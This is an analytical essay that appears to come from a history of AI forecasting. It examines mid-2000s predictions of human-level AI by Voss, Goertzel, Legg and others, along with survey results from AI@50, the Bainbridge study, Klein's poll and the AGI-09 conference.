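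The criterion helps to explain the early date, because the builders only have to write the part that learns. Voss expected the machine to then become a good programmer, improve its own design and, within months, reason substantially better than people. He thought practical limits, such as the time needed to install new hardware, would stop this from happening overnight.

Voss warned his audience that he had no room to support his more controversial statements, but he had given the supporting argument three years earlier in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). He proposed that general intelligence consists of a small number of basic abilities working together. The system has to remember and recognise patterns, relate them to each other, learn actions, use feedback about its goals, and adjust its own settings. He believed that abstract thought, language and logic were elaborations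 of these abilities and needed no new mechanism. He cited the small genetic differences between humans and other higher animals, and the short time evolution took to produce them. His company therefore aimed for animal-level intelligence first, and he called language and formal logic "a costly sideshow" at that stage.

This evidence doesn't fully support Voss's argument. Evolution may have made only modest changes to turn an ape's brain into a human one, but it started with an ape's brain, and Voss's company had no equivalent. In 2002 he wrote that its work "barely approaches higher-level animal cognition". In the first tests, all in simulated two-dimensional worlds, the system was to learn what a guarded building normally looks like and report disturbances, learn the names of a hundred objects, and find its way around a maze. Voss acknowledged that other programs had done such things many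 times. The new part would be a single system that did them all without being programmed for each task. Deduction, abstract concepts, language and problem-solving were left for later, so the company still had to build almost all the abilities that separate a person from a dog.

Voss thought existing hardware was good enough for practical AGI, given the right design. The company's prototype ran on one ordinary PC, which could process several complex patterns per second. By Moravec's estimate, such a PC was tens of thousands of times slower than the brain. Voss wrote that scaling the system up to human storage and processing capacity would take "very substantial resources", but he didn't estimate how much computing that was or when it would be affordable. The three-to-six-year projection left little time for this scaling.

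He also offered an explanation for why nobody had succeeded yet. He said, in what he admitted was a caricature, that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% thought a human-level machine was impossible or very far off. Of those who remained, 80% worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the final group had a poor conceptual framework. By these figures, only one AI researcher in 625 was doing useful work on AGI.

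Voss blamed the field's disappointments on a lack of people trying, much as Moravec had blamed them on slow computers. If Voss was right, the earlier failures are only weak evidence that AGI is hard. But it could still be hard, and a small company could finish it in three to six years only if it were fairly easy.

### Goertzel: a schedule and several dates

Goertzel was making similar claims about Novamente, his company's system, in the same week. In *A General Theory of the Development of Forms* (2005), a blog post of 8 December, he described its high-level design as "basically completed". Many details were still open, but he thought it best to settle them while building and testing the system. Six days earlier, he had written on the same blog that AGI was "very possible with 3-8 years effort" by a small, brilliant team with a good design such as his. Counted from then, that means between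 2008 and 2013.

By the middle of 2006 Novamente had a project plan with dates. SFAM (2006), in *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!*, a blog post, quoted a summary of the plan from the website Betterhumans. With proper funding, Novamente expected to have human-level AI in six years, or by about 2012. The summary gave these milestones:

- 2006 or 2007: an "autonomous intelligent infant" in a simulated world
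- 2009 at the latest: the equivalent of a young child
- 2010 at the earliest: a "strongly self-modifying AI"
- 2014 at the latest: an AI that can reason abstractly and communicate in complex English

SFAM wished the company well but wondered whether outsiders would agree if it declared success. The last milestone leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since a program might discuss philosophy in complex English and still be unable to do a paralegal's job.

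Also in 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", which implies a date of 2016. A Singularity is a more ambitious target than a single human-level machine.

In a lecture published a few months later, Goertzel (2007) compared two routes to AGI. One was to learn how the brain works and reproduce its processes, as Kurzweil expected engineers to do. Goertzel thought this would take until around 2040, because neuroscientists did not understand higher-level thought at all. The other was to use ideas from cognitive science and the best available algorithms, whether or not the brain works that way. He thought this could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020 if there were a concerted effort to fund the work. He also thought his own project might do it in five years.

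Voss had also rejected copying the brain, arguing that engineers found it much easier to build aeroplanes than to reverse-engineer birds. The computer science route meant nobody would have to wait for the neuroscientists, but Goertzel acknowledged that it was riskier. He argued that reproducing what the brain does must eventually work, whereas with an original design, "Maybe we're not smart enough, maybe the designs we think of will fail."

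He made all of these forecasts within about fifteen months:

| When he gave it | What he expected | Year | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | AGI | 2008–2013 | A small, brilliant team with a good design |
| By June 2006 | Human-level AI from Novamente | about 2012, with the last milestone by 2014 | Proper funding |
| 2006 | A positive Singularity | 2016 | A real effort |
| Early 2007 | AGI from Novamente | about 2012 | Enough funding, and everything goes right |
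| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI by computer science | 2020 | A concerted funding effort |
| Early 2007 | AGI by copying the brain | about 2040 | None stated |

The dates don't really contradict each other, since they concern different routes and targets and assume different amounts of luck. Goertzel thought five years was possible if everything went well for his own project, while 2020 allowed for somebody else to succeed or for some things to go wrong. Quoting only one of the dates can make him sound much bolder or more cautious than he was. He also didn't claim much precision. He said that 2020 "has a nice ring to it" and that he had taken it "not quite out of a hat", though he had no time to explain his reasoning.

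### What Novamente could do

Novamente was a large program that combined logical reasoning, probability and evolutionary learning, in which the computer varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Goertzel said it was "maybe 40 percent" complete by early 2007. His team had worked on it since 2001, mostly in their spare time, and three people had only recently started working on it full-time.

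The system controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world that the team had built with video game software. A human teacher controlled a second figure and could type messages to the system. The team planned to raise an artificial baby that would learn everything from its own experience and its teacher. So far the lessons were very simple, such as playing fetch. In another, the teacher hid an object to see whether the AI remembered that it still existed, something human babies learn in their first year or two. The figure walked awkwardly, the software had bugs, and the team hadn't yet done much work on language learning.

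The company had already used parts of Novamente in commercial projects for the US National Institutes of Health and an army intelligence command, among others. But those customers wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns in data or analysing language. None would pay for what Goertzel called the long and difficult process of building a system that could understand itself. The income therefore came from narrow AI and was little evidence that the general system would work.

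### From a list of parts to a date

Goertzel measured progress partly by how much of the Novamente program had been built and partly by stages of child development that he adapted from the psychologist Jean Piaget. A child goes from infancy to a "concrete operational" stage, with a richer range of mental operations, and then to a "formal" stage of abstract reasoning and hypotheses. Later psychologists added a reflective stage. Goertzel placed Novamente in infancy and wanted it to master each stage before the team moved on to the next.

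He had a proper estimate of the work for the first stage, a fully functional artificial infant. He expected it to take seven to ten person-years of programming and testing, and to be about one year away with a bit more funding. Those figures are consistent if seven to ten people worked on it full-time. His three full-time staff would have needed between two and three and a half years. This is normal project planning, and there's no obvious reason to think the estimate was badly wrong. It put the infant a little later than the 2006 schedule, which had set a deadline of 2007, but the extra money had not arrived.

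The published milestones include dates for a young child and for abstract reasoning, but Goertzel did not estimate the person-years these later stages would take, such as going from an infant-level AI to a child-level one. It is hard to see what he could have based such an estimate on, because nobody had ever done it. He could estimate only the first stage from experience, and most of the work needed to reach human-level AI came after that.

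The 40% figure has a similar weakness, because it measures how much of the code was written rather than how close the program was to intelligence. If the team had written 40% of the code since 2001, it would have finished the rest in about 2015 at the same pace, or much sooner with more people. But Goertzel expected the most important features of a mind, such as a sense of self and awareness of its own thinking, to emerge from the interaction of the parts, since nobody could program them in directly.

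Goertzel illustrated this with a process he called map encapsulation. A system that often used its memory items for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together would detect the pattern and create a single new item for cat-related things, which it could then use in further reasoning. He thought that a system that did the same with patterns in its own behaviour would form a model of itself, and that this model would change its behaviour and create more patterns to detect. He believed that if he could get this feedback to work, he could get reflective awareness to work too.

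The first part of this is a programming task, and a good programmer can say roughly how long it will take. Whether the feedback then produces self-awareness is a scientific question that the team could answer only by running the finished program. Goertzel said it was not obvious how to get these properties to emerge. If they failed to appear, he would have to revise the design, and some of the finished 40% might be useless. A complete design is therefore a reason to expect that an experiment will soon be ready, but it is little help in estimating how many such experiments will fail before one works.

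Goertzel knew that even ordinary software estimates are unreliable. He remarked that Microsoft could not predict how long the next version of Windows would take, although it had made several before.

It was also hard for anyone else to check the design. Goertzel wrote in his 2005 blog that nobody, including the rest of his team, had appreciated most of its subtlety. That October a publisher had rejected his draft book about it without a full review, after the editor showed it to a distinguished AI professor who thought a book with such a broad scope could not be serious academic work. Goertzel was understandably annoyed that they had not read it properly. But by his own account the draft contained only a handful of experimental results, so even a sympathetic reader would have had to judge the design mostly on his arguments.

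The few people qualified to judge Novamente did not all agree about it. In 2002 Voss and Legg wrote the part of Voss's essay that compared his system with others. They considered Novamente's aims the closest to those of Voss's system, but thought that Novamente relied too much on concepts and reasoning methods that its designers had built in. Built-in symbols had caused problems in AI for fifty years, because they may have no meaning for a machine that did not learn them from contact with the world, and because systems based on them tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

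By 2007 Novamente was learning in a simulated world, which partly answers this criticism. Goertzel, in turn, complained that rival approaches based on neural and evolutionary learning hardly dealt with language or abstract reasoning. His complaint applies fairly well to Voss, who was using a kind of neural network and had put off language and logic.

Voss and Goertzel both thought that somebody could build AGI within a few years from existing ideas, but they disagreed about which ideas. Each thought that methods like the other's left out something important. One of them could still have been right, but an outsider who heard both would have learned that an intelligent, experienced developer can believe a design is complete when it isn't.

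The best reason to take the developers' dates seriously is that someone with a working design would know it before anyone else. That person might well find that reviewers and investors didn't understand the design. But someone whose design will never work is likely to have the same experience, so Goertzel's difficulties don't help us judge whether his design would work.

### The argument from funding

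Most of Goertzel's dates were conditional forecasts of the type Armstrong and Sotala call "plans" in their classification of AI predictions. When critics later questioned his record, he replied that, as far as he could recall, every projection for his own work had assumed adequate funding, which Novamente had never had.

His statements from 2005 to 2007 support his claim. He gave his estimate of three to eight years while complaining about money. Some potential investors had recently turned him down, partly, he thought, because the design was too complicated for them to understand. He joked that he might be heading for "Babbagedom", after Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but never managed to build it. It would be unfair to count 2013 as a failed prediction of his, as 2015 is for Voss, who said without conditions that AGI would arrive.

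This defence makes the forecast much less informative, though, because in 2005 Goertzel acknowledged that the money might never come. He was also vague about how much would be enough. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (April 2007) reported his claim that a Manhattan Project-style effort could produce general AI in less than a decade. In his later reply to critics, he said that nothing on that scale was necessary. By then he was working on OpenCogPrime, a successor to Novamente with a similar design, and thought it reasonably likely to lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that $1.5 million a year might be enough for "amazing results" within three years, with care and without too much bad luck. He thought volunteers might even reach the goal with no funding, though he considered that path particularly difficult.

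The total cost therefore ranged from nothing to about $100 million, or more if the Manhattan Project is included. A range this wide makes it hard to say when the condition has been met. If a team spent $5 million and failed, Goertzel could reasonably reply that it had needed $100 million.

Goertzel had already tried to build a thinking machine at an earlier company, Webmind, which had more than 120 employees and was well funded for a brief period. That attempt failed, so money was not the only obstacle. Novamente might still have succeeded with the same support, because Goertzel had a new design by 2005 and had presumably learned from the old one.

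His talks are also hard to reconcile with a strict funding condition. After "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006, he spoke on "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2007 (*Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*). In 2009 he told the same annual conference that he had seven years left (The New Atlantis, 2009). All three point to 2016. If he meant ten years of properly funded work, the number should have stayed at ten until the funding arrived. He did remind the 2009 audience that it had been ten years "if we really tried", and the countdown was probably partly showmanship, but many listeners would have remembered the date without the condition.

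Futurismic noted that Goertzel, as head of an AI company, probably had a vested interest in the claim. Developers who need investors have a reason to name an early date, since few people would put money into a project due in 2060. This doesn't make the estimate dishonest, and in the same reply Goertzel said that he had neither a proof that the design would work nor a rigorous calculation behind his dates. He also told critics, in effect, that his decision to build the system did not depend much on the date. He would consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate of three to ten years were wrong by a factor of five, which would make it 15 to 50 years, though a factor of ten would give him pause.

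A shortage of money also changed what the developers did. Voss had warned in 2002 that commercial considerations sometimes take over AGI projects. His own company started selling products after completing its first engine in 2008, and its general research was then "essentially halted", as he told Futurism in *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*.

### Legg: growing computers and a missing piece

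Legg's reasoning was closer to the futurists'. Around 2001 he read Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that the book convinced him computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

Legg reasoned that when computing and data are plentiful, an algorithm that keeps improving with more of both becomes very valuable, so more people look for such algorithms and are likely to find some. Better algorithms then make computing and data more valuable, which attracts more investment. He worked out that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a system on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big advances around then that would eventually lead to AGI. This argument did not depend on any estimate of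 the brain's speed.

He gave this account more than twenty years later, when companies were already training language models in roughly this way, so he may have remembered his reasoning as neater than it was. In his 2009 forecast he discussed computing power at length but did not mention the growth of data. He had certainly chosen the date by then, since he wrote in the same forecast that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the past ten years.

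Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, an annual review posted on his blog on 7 December, replaced the single year with a probability distribution. The mode, or most likely year, was still 2025. The mean, or probability-weighted average, was 2028, later than the mode because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He didn't define "roughly human level", but he predicted that sceptics would deny it had happened when it did.

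Legg gave reasons from three fields, starting with hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The second figure is higher than even Kurzweil's estimate of what a detailed copy of a brain would need. A PC with two good graphics cards could already do 10¹³ operations per second on suitable work, and Legg had read that somewhat weaker cards trained one kind of neural network about a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor.

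Legg concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore", and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. This resembles Voss's view, but Legg thought more computing would still help, because researchers could test more ideas and the algorithm they found would not have to be as efficient. If he was right, progress in hardware brings the discovery of the software closer, whereas most hardware extrapolations treated the wait for each as separate.

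In neuroscience, Legg was most encouraged by research on how the brain learns from reward. Scientists had found that it uses something like temporal difference learning, a method AI researchers already used. The learner keeps predicting how much reward is coming, and corrects itself whenever a later prediction is higher or lower than the one before. Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand this part of the brain within ten years, and they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. He thought each hint like this greatly narrowed the range of designs that AGI builders had to search.

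He called the cortex, which handles much of perception and thought, "the really tough nut to crack". He did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years, but guessed that machine learning researchers would produce a good enough substitute within ten, perhaps by developing the layered neural networks of the time. An AGI could then combine this substitute with learning from reward.

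Legg, like Goertzel, worked from a list of parts, but he said one of the most important parts did not exist yet, and he allowed time for someone to invent it. In a reply to a reader, he mentioned "serious mountains to be climbed" in working out how some key components would function. His ten years for the missing part was a guess, but it makes it easier to examine how he got from the list to the date. A reader who thought a substitute for the cortex would take thirty years could adjust the date to match.

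In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected that the range was too narrow. He doubted that most people with Legg's intelligence and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would make similar predictions. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation for their disagreement before he could be 90% sure of a period of only 18 years. Shulman gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both fields, who disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90%.

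Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing together. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Of Tenenbaum, Legg said "Let's hope that he's right", and added that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science. Legg didn't expect that field to help much with AGI, though he said he hadn't had much exposure to it. This explains why Legg kept his central date, but it doesn't really answer Shulman, because Legg could have been right that his three fields were the best guide and still have been too sure of when they would lead to AGI.

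The developers' agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. Legg had worked for Goertzel and had written part of an essay with Voss. He also took the starting point of his forecast from Kurzweil, whose date of 2029 is close to Legg's.

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. This forecast was considerably less certain than his earlier one, since he was now 80% confident in a 32-year range rather than 90% confident in an 18-year range. Yet at the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028.

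## What did academic researchers and other surveyed experts expect?

Few academic AI researchers published their own dates for human-level AI around 2005. The best evidence of what they expected comes from AI@50, the field's fiftieth-anniversary conference, held at Dartmouth College on 13–15 July 2006. The audience voted on when machines would match human intelligence, and most voters thought it would take more than 50 years or never happen. Three other surveys from 2005 to 2009 covered one group each: technology experts in general, people who answered an online poll, and people at a conference on general AI. Their median answers ranged from about 2040 to 2085.

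### The vote at Dartmouth

The organisers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, gave the audience wireless voting devices and asked 39 multiple-choice questions over the three days. They did not publish the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes three from the organisers' records, all from the first day.

The main question asked for "the earliest" that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Here are the answers, next to those for a question about when people would understand the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, well enough to simulate human thought:

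| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's architecture well enough |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) |
| Total votes | 123 | 110 |

Only 23 of the 123 voters (19%) expected such machines by 2056, and nine expected them within 25 years. In Michie's 1972 poll, 59% had expected adult-level machine intelligence within 50 years. The comparison is rough, because Michie's wording was less demanding and he doesn't seem to have offered "never" as an answer. Still, the lower share is consistent with the disappointments in AI research between the two polls.

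The Dartmouth vote can't be averaged into a single date because the answer "more than 50 years" has no upper limit and 41% of voters gave no date.

The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone whose best guess was 2070 might have thought 2050 just about possible and given that as "the earliest" date. If voters took the phrase literally, their best guesses were later than the table suggests.

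"Every other aspect" probably had the opposite effect, because it sets a high standard. A machine that could do every office job but had no imagination or feelings would not meet it. A voter could therefore expect machines to take over most intellectual work by 2040 and still answer "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people may have read the question as partly about consciousness. Anyone who read it that way and agreed with Gelernter that software cannot produce a conscious mind would have had to choose "never", whatever they thought machines would be able to do.

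Answers to the question about the brain give this reading some support. Fifty people said machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence, but only 15 said nobody would ever understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought. So at least 35 of the 50 either expected that understanding to come eventually or skipped the question. Most of the 50 apparently had some reason for their answer other than the brain being too complicated to understand.

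The organisers also asked about the brain's "basic operations (mental steps)", and 89 people voted:

- 5 said scientists already understood enough to simulate human thought
- 11 said they would within 10 years
- 9 said within 25 years
- 19 said within 50 years
- 26 said "within the next 100 years or more"
- 19 said never

Nearly half the voters on each brain question expected scientists to understand enough by 2056, compared with 19% who expected the machines by then. Some may have thought engineers would need decades to turn the science into a working system. Others may have thought that simulating thought would still leave out important aspects of intelligence. Differences in the number of voters could explain only a little of the gap. At least 28 of the 51 people who expected scientists to understand the architecture by 2056 did not vote for the machines arriving by then.

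In their own survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions. Only 4% of respondents said the chance of such a machine existing would never reach 50%. The different wording may explain only part of the drop from 41% in the earlier survey, because Müller and Bostrom also polled different people several years later.

### Who voted

The audience included many prominent AI researchers, a few theorists, and several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whose attendance DARPA had paid for. Muehlhauser thought many of the voters were probably students, not experts. But Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, described the voters as a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers" who mostly did not work on AGI.

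Nobody recorded who cast which vote, but even if 40 of the 123 voters were students and all 40 answered "more than 50 years" or "never", a smaller but still large majority of the other voters, 60 of 83 (72%), would have given one of those two answers.

The younger attendees also knew the current research well, though they had less experience of how long such problems take to solve. Younger scientists and postdoctoral fellows gave most of the presentations, according to *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth.

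A more serious limitation is that the voters were one audience at one event, not a random sample of the field. The sample was still reasonably broad, since the speakers included philosophers and people who worked on robots, vision, language and chess. Nobody asked the voters how sure they were.

### What the founders expected

Five attendees of the original 1956 project returned for the anniversary and were asked what AI would be like in 2056. As a group, they were more hopeful than the voters. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by then, though not assured. Ray Solomonoff, who was 80 and still working on machine learning, said that really smart machines were not far off. He was more worried about politics, because computing gives individuals and governments great power that they can misuse. He told The Dartmouth that he expected "a lot of progress in the next few years".

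Oliver Selfridge expected that by 2056 computers would do more planning and have something like feelings, but would not reach human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination, and hoped that people would always control them. Marvin Minsky gave no date, but said progress depended on a few bright researchers following their own ideas instead of their advisers'. He complained that too many students who might have done this were starting companies or going into law.

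Although Solomonoff and More had both been present at the beginning of the field and watched it for fifty years, they disagreed about its prospects. Solomonoff thought smart machines were fairly close, while More thought machines would probably never have an important part of human intelligence.

### How researchers received Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil also spoke at AI@50, where he argued that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. Many people there disagreed. Only 7% of voters expected machines with every aspect of human intelligence in that time, which suggests that few people there shared his view. Passing the Turing test is less demanding, however, so a vote on his exact claim might have shown somewhat more support.

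More voters agreed with his forecast that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. 28% expected that within 25 years scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought, and 25% expected them to understand its architecture. Only a minority shared his view of neuroscience, but it had about four times as much support as the conclusion he drew from it.

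On 16 July, the day after AI@50 closed, McCarthy spoke at another anniversary meeting, for fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. One of his slides was titled "When will we have human-level AI? Kurzweil's blunder". Chao and Aggarwal, who took notes at the meeting, recorded the title but not what McCarthy thought the blunder was.

McCarthy probably explained it in another, undated set of slides. In them he asked whether AI has its own "Moore's law", remarked that Kurzweil seemed to think AI performance doubled every two years, and answered "No." He also asked whether "more of the same" would produce human-level AI. His examples were computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural networks, and more facts for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He again answered "No" and said the field most likely needed "fundamental new ideas".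 His estimate was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", the same range he had given in 1977.

This objection is weaker against Kurzweil than against Moravec, because Kurzweil expected engineers to get the new ideas from the brain. To refute him, McCarthy would have had to show that brain research would not supply the missing ideas in time, and he does not seem to have tried to do so in either set of slides.

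Some of McCarthy's colleagues were more hopeful about brain research. Tom Mitchell, who worked on machine learning, gave a talk at the fellows' meeting called "Artificial Intelligence meets Brain Science". According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes, he said that the brain "has already solved AI" and that progress in studying it was accelerating. He suggested that AI researchers learn from this work and help direct it. One of his examples was research on learning from reward, which also encouraged Legg. But Mitchell pointed out that machine learning and the brain worked in dramatically different ways, and the notes do not record him giving a date for human-level AI.

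### Why academics expected a long wait

The most common reason was that nobody knew how to give a machine common sense. Moor told The Dartmouth that researchers "did some of the hard stuff early", while some of the easy stuff was almost impossible. Computers could prove theorems in 1956, but they still lacked the background knowledge that people gather over a lifetime and use without noticing. Moor said that if you tell a machine something is a stairway, it doesn't think about going up or down.

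McCarthy had been trying to solve this with logic for decades, and he could say quite precisely what was missing. He named three classical problems, which a robot would meet if somebody asked it to carry a cup of coffee to the next room:

- The frame problem is how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged. Moving the cup does not repaint the walls or change the day of the week, and nobody can write a separate rule for each such fact.
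- The ramification problem is how to work out an action's indirect effects. The coffee moves with the cup, and if the robot trips, the carpet gets wet.
- The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action depends on. The robot can deliver the coffee unless the door is locked, or somebody has glued the cup to the table, and so on without end.

People cope with this partly by jumping to conclusions and taking them back. For example, they assume that coffee is hot until they hear that it was made yesterday. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one, so researchers had developed "non-monotonic" systems that let a program withdraw a conclusion. Researchers had solved particular cases, but in 2006 McCarthy still listed how to do non-monotonic reasoning "in general" as an open question.

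Researchers who did not share his enthusiasm for logic had similar complaints. Minsky said he had been disappointed in the course of AI since 1980 and wanted more people to work on reasoning, common-sense knowledge and neural networks. He mentioned Eugene Charniak's work on children's stories. In one example, a character wonders whether a boy will like a kite, and a child understands at once that the kite might be a present. A program could be made to follow one such story, but Chao and Aggarwal record Minsky's complaint that it would have to "start from scratch" with the next.

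At a panel the previous day, the chair asked senior researchers what the field most needed in the next five years. Candace Sidner, who worked on conversation between people and computers, said that meaning was hard and that researchers had not worked on it enough. She thought that progress on meaning and progress on representing knowledge depended on each other. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, pointed out that the robots then in use were "navigation machines", which could move around but not handle objects in an ordinary, untidy room. The panel was discussing how to get started on these basic abilities.

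The researchers also disagreed about how a machine should acquire its knowledge, a question to which Voss and Goertzel each had an answer. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, wanted the field to build one very large knowledge base so that newcomers would not have to start from nothing. McCarthy replied that this might be "a fundamental mistake". Selfridge thought a system first had to want something, as children do. An audience member said that getting knowledge into systems was too hard, and that language researchers should concentrate on having machines acquire it by reading, as people often do.

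Without a general theory of learning, nobody could calculate what it would take to get from a program that learned to recognise typefaces to one that could learn whatever a child can.

The field had also split into specialities whose members often did not work together. At the fellows' meeting, Karen Spärck Jones, who worked on language and information retrieval, said this was unsurprising because every other subject had split too. But she worried that AI might have done so too early, before its researchers had enough knowledge in common. At AI@50, Minsky had complained that too many researchers worked on whatever was popular and published only their successes, so others could not learn what had failed.

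McCarthy thought that individuals doing basic research were more likely to reach human-level AI than programmes recommended by committees. He said that none of his own work had been on a topic suggested by a committee. He proposed fellowships for young researchers, hoping that one in twenty would make a breakthrough. He did not say how many breakthroughs the field needed, which a forecaster would want to know.

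These are good reasons to doubt that a small company would succeed in ten years. Its design would fail if even one important part were missing, and most of these researchers could name several missing parts from their own experience. But these reasons do not show that AI would take more than 50 years. A single discovery might solve several of the problems at once, or each problem might contain others nobody had noticed. The evidence supports McCarthy's range of five to 500 years better than it supports "more than 50 years". Nobody at either meeting seems to have calculated how long it would take to find the missing ideas, so voters who chose the later date were relying on judgement, as Goertzel was for most of his schedule.

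### Technology experts outside AI

The latest median date of the period came mostly from people who did not work on AI. William Sims Bainbridge, of the US National Science Foundation, consulted 26 contributors to a series of reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were coming together. He asked them when each of 76 predicted applications would arrive and how beneficial it would be. The answers form an appendix to Bainbridge and Roco (2005), *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*.

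The median date for having "the computing power and scientific knowledge" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085, the latest date for any of the 76 applications. This is a date for being able to build the machines, so the machines themselves might come later. Kurzweil's dates for the computing power and the knowledge were about sixty years earlier.

Their other answers show that they were not pessimistic about technology in general, or even about AI products. They expected many people to carry a personal AI adviser by 2025 that understood their emotions and helped them to make decisions. They also expected:

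- affordable sequencing of each individual's genes by 2035
- a complete map of the connections in the human brain by 2050
- a scientific description of beliefs, desires and intentions as well-defined computational processes by 2070

The median dates suggest that respondents expected scientists to map the brain, then learn how it produces thought, and finally become able to build an equivalent. Each median was calculated separately, so this sequence may not match any one respondent's view. Kurzweil expected roughly the same order but thought it would all take twenty years, while the respondents allowed 35 years for the steps after the map.

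The 2085 figure may reflect little expertise in AI. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* found that the contributors seemed to be mostly from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, and that few worked on AI. Its examples include an official responsible for behavioural and cognitive science, someone from a defence agency and someone from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. The contributors also had to date 75 other developments, from smart clothing to mining asteroids, so they probably did not spend long on this one. Bainbridge wrote that nobody could expect them to predict accurately, and he regarded their answers as a convenient way to record how far they thought there was to go.

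### An online poll

In August 2007 Bruce Klein asked people online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 answers, far more than the other surveys received. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that about half of the answers gave dates before 2050.

Klein described the people who gave these 888 answers only as "friends". At the time he worked for Novamente and for the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with machines smarter than people, so his friends were presumably much more interested in the subject than most people and more likely to think such machines possible. A random sample of 888 experts would have estimated the share to within about three percentage points, but collecting more answers from friends doesn't correct for this bias.

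Klein also asked when AI would "surpass" human intelligence, which should come after AI matches it, and he did not define either level. The poll is reasonable evidence that many people around the AGI movement did not expect success within ten years, even though Novamente's plan had a final milestone in 2014. It is weak evidence of what researchers in general expected.

### The AGI conference of 2009

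Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel did a more careful survey in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people working on general AI. They questioned 21 participants, including six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. The others included leaders of independent research groups, people from technology companies and a patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research.

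The participants gave dates for several levels of probability, so the results show how unsure they were. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives these median dates for a machine that passes the Turing test:

- 10% chance by 2020
- 50% chance by 2040
- 90% chance by 2075

The typical participant allowed 55 years between the date by which success was just possible and the date by which it was very likely. Legg's 90% confidence range, given in December of the same year, spanned only 18 years. The middle estimate was also well after the dates Voss and Goertzel had given for their own systems. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported strong disagreement about the timing, but every participant gave machines at least a 10% chance of reaching some of the milestones within a few decades.

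The other milestones were passing third-grade exams, which American children take at about nine, doing Nobel-quality research, and surpassing human intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade exams and 2045 for the Nobel-quality research. Participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before any of the others, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality research would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine pretending to be human has to hide its superior abilities. Another pointed out that better language software might pass the third-grade exams without being as intelligent as a child.

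Survey participants expected the dates to change by only a few years if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typing error, some saw a figure of $1 billion, but even that was vastly more than the field was getting. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several feared that so much money would slow progress because scholars would spend their time on fundraising and administration. They cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort in the 1980s that had followed one approach and failed. Several preferred giving modest grants to many groups.

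This counts against the argument that the developers lacked only money. Goertzel and colleagues thought the participants were probably sincere, since the participants would have benefited most from a larger budget. The participants' view does not directly contradict Goertzel's own forecasts, because he was asking for a few million dollars a year for a design he considered nearly complete. But his colleagues at the conference evidently thought that important ideas were still missing, which put them closer to McCarthy than to Voss.

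The survey's sample was very small, and people who attend a conference on building AGI are likely to be optimistic about it. Their written answers were not anonymous, and the team that collected them included a leading developer, which may have influenced some participants. The meaning of "Turing test" was also unclear. The team told participants who asked to imagine a one-hour conversation instead of a five-minute one, but those who did not ask may have had the easier test in mind. Even the one-hour version is probably easier than Kurzweil's examination by a committee of experts, and much easier than simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

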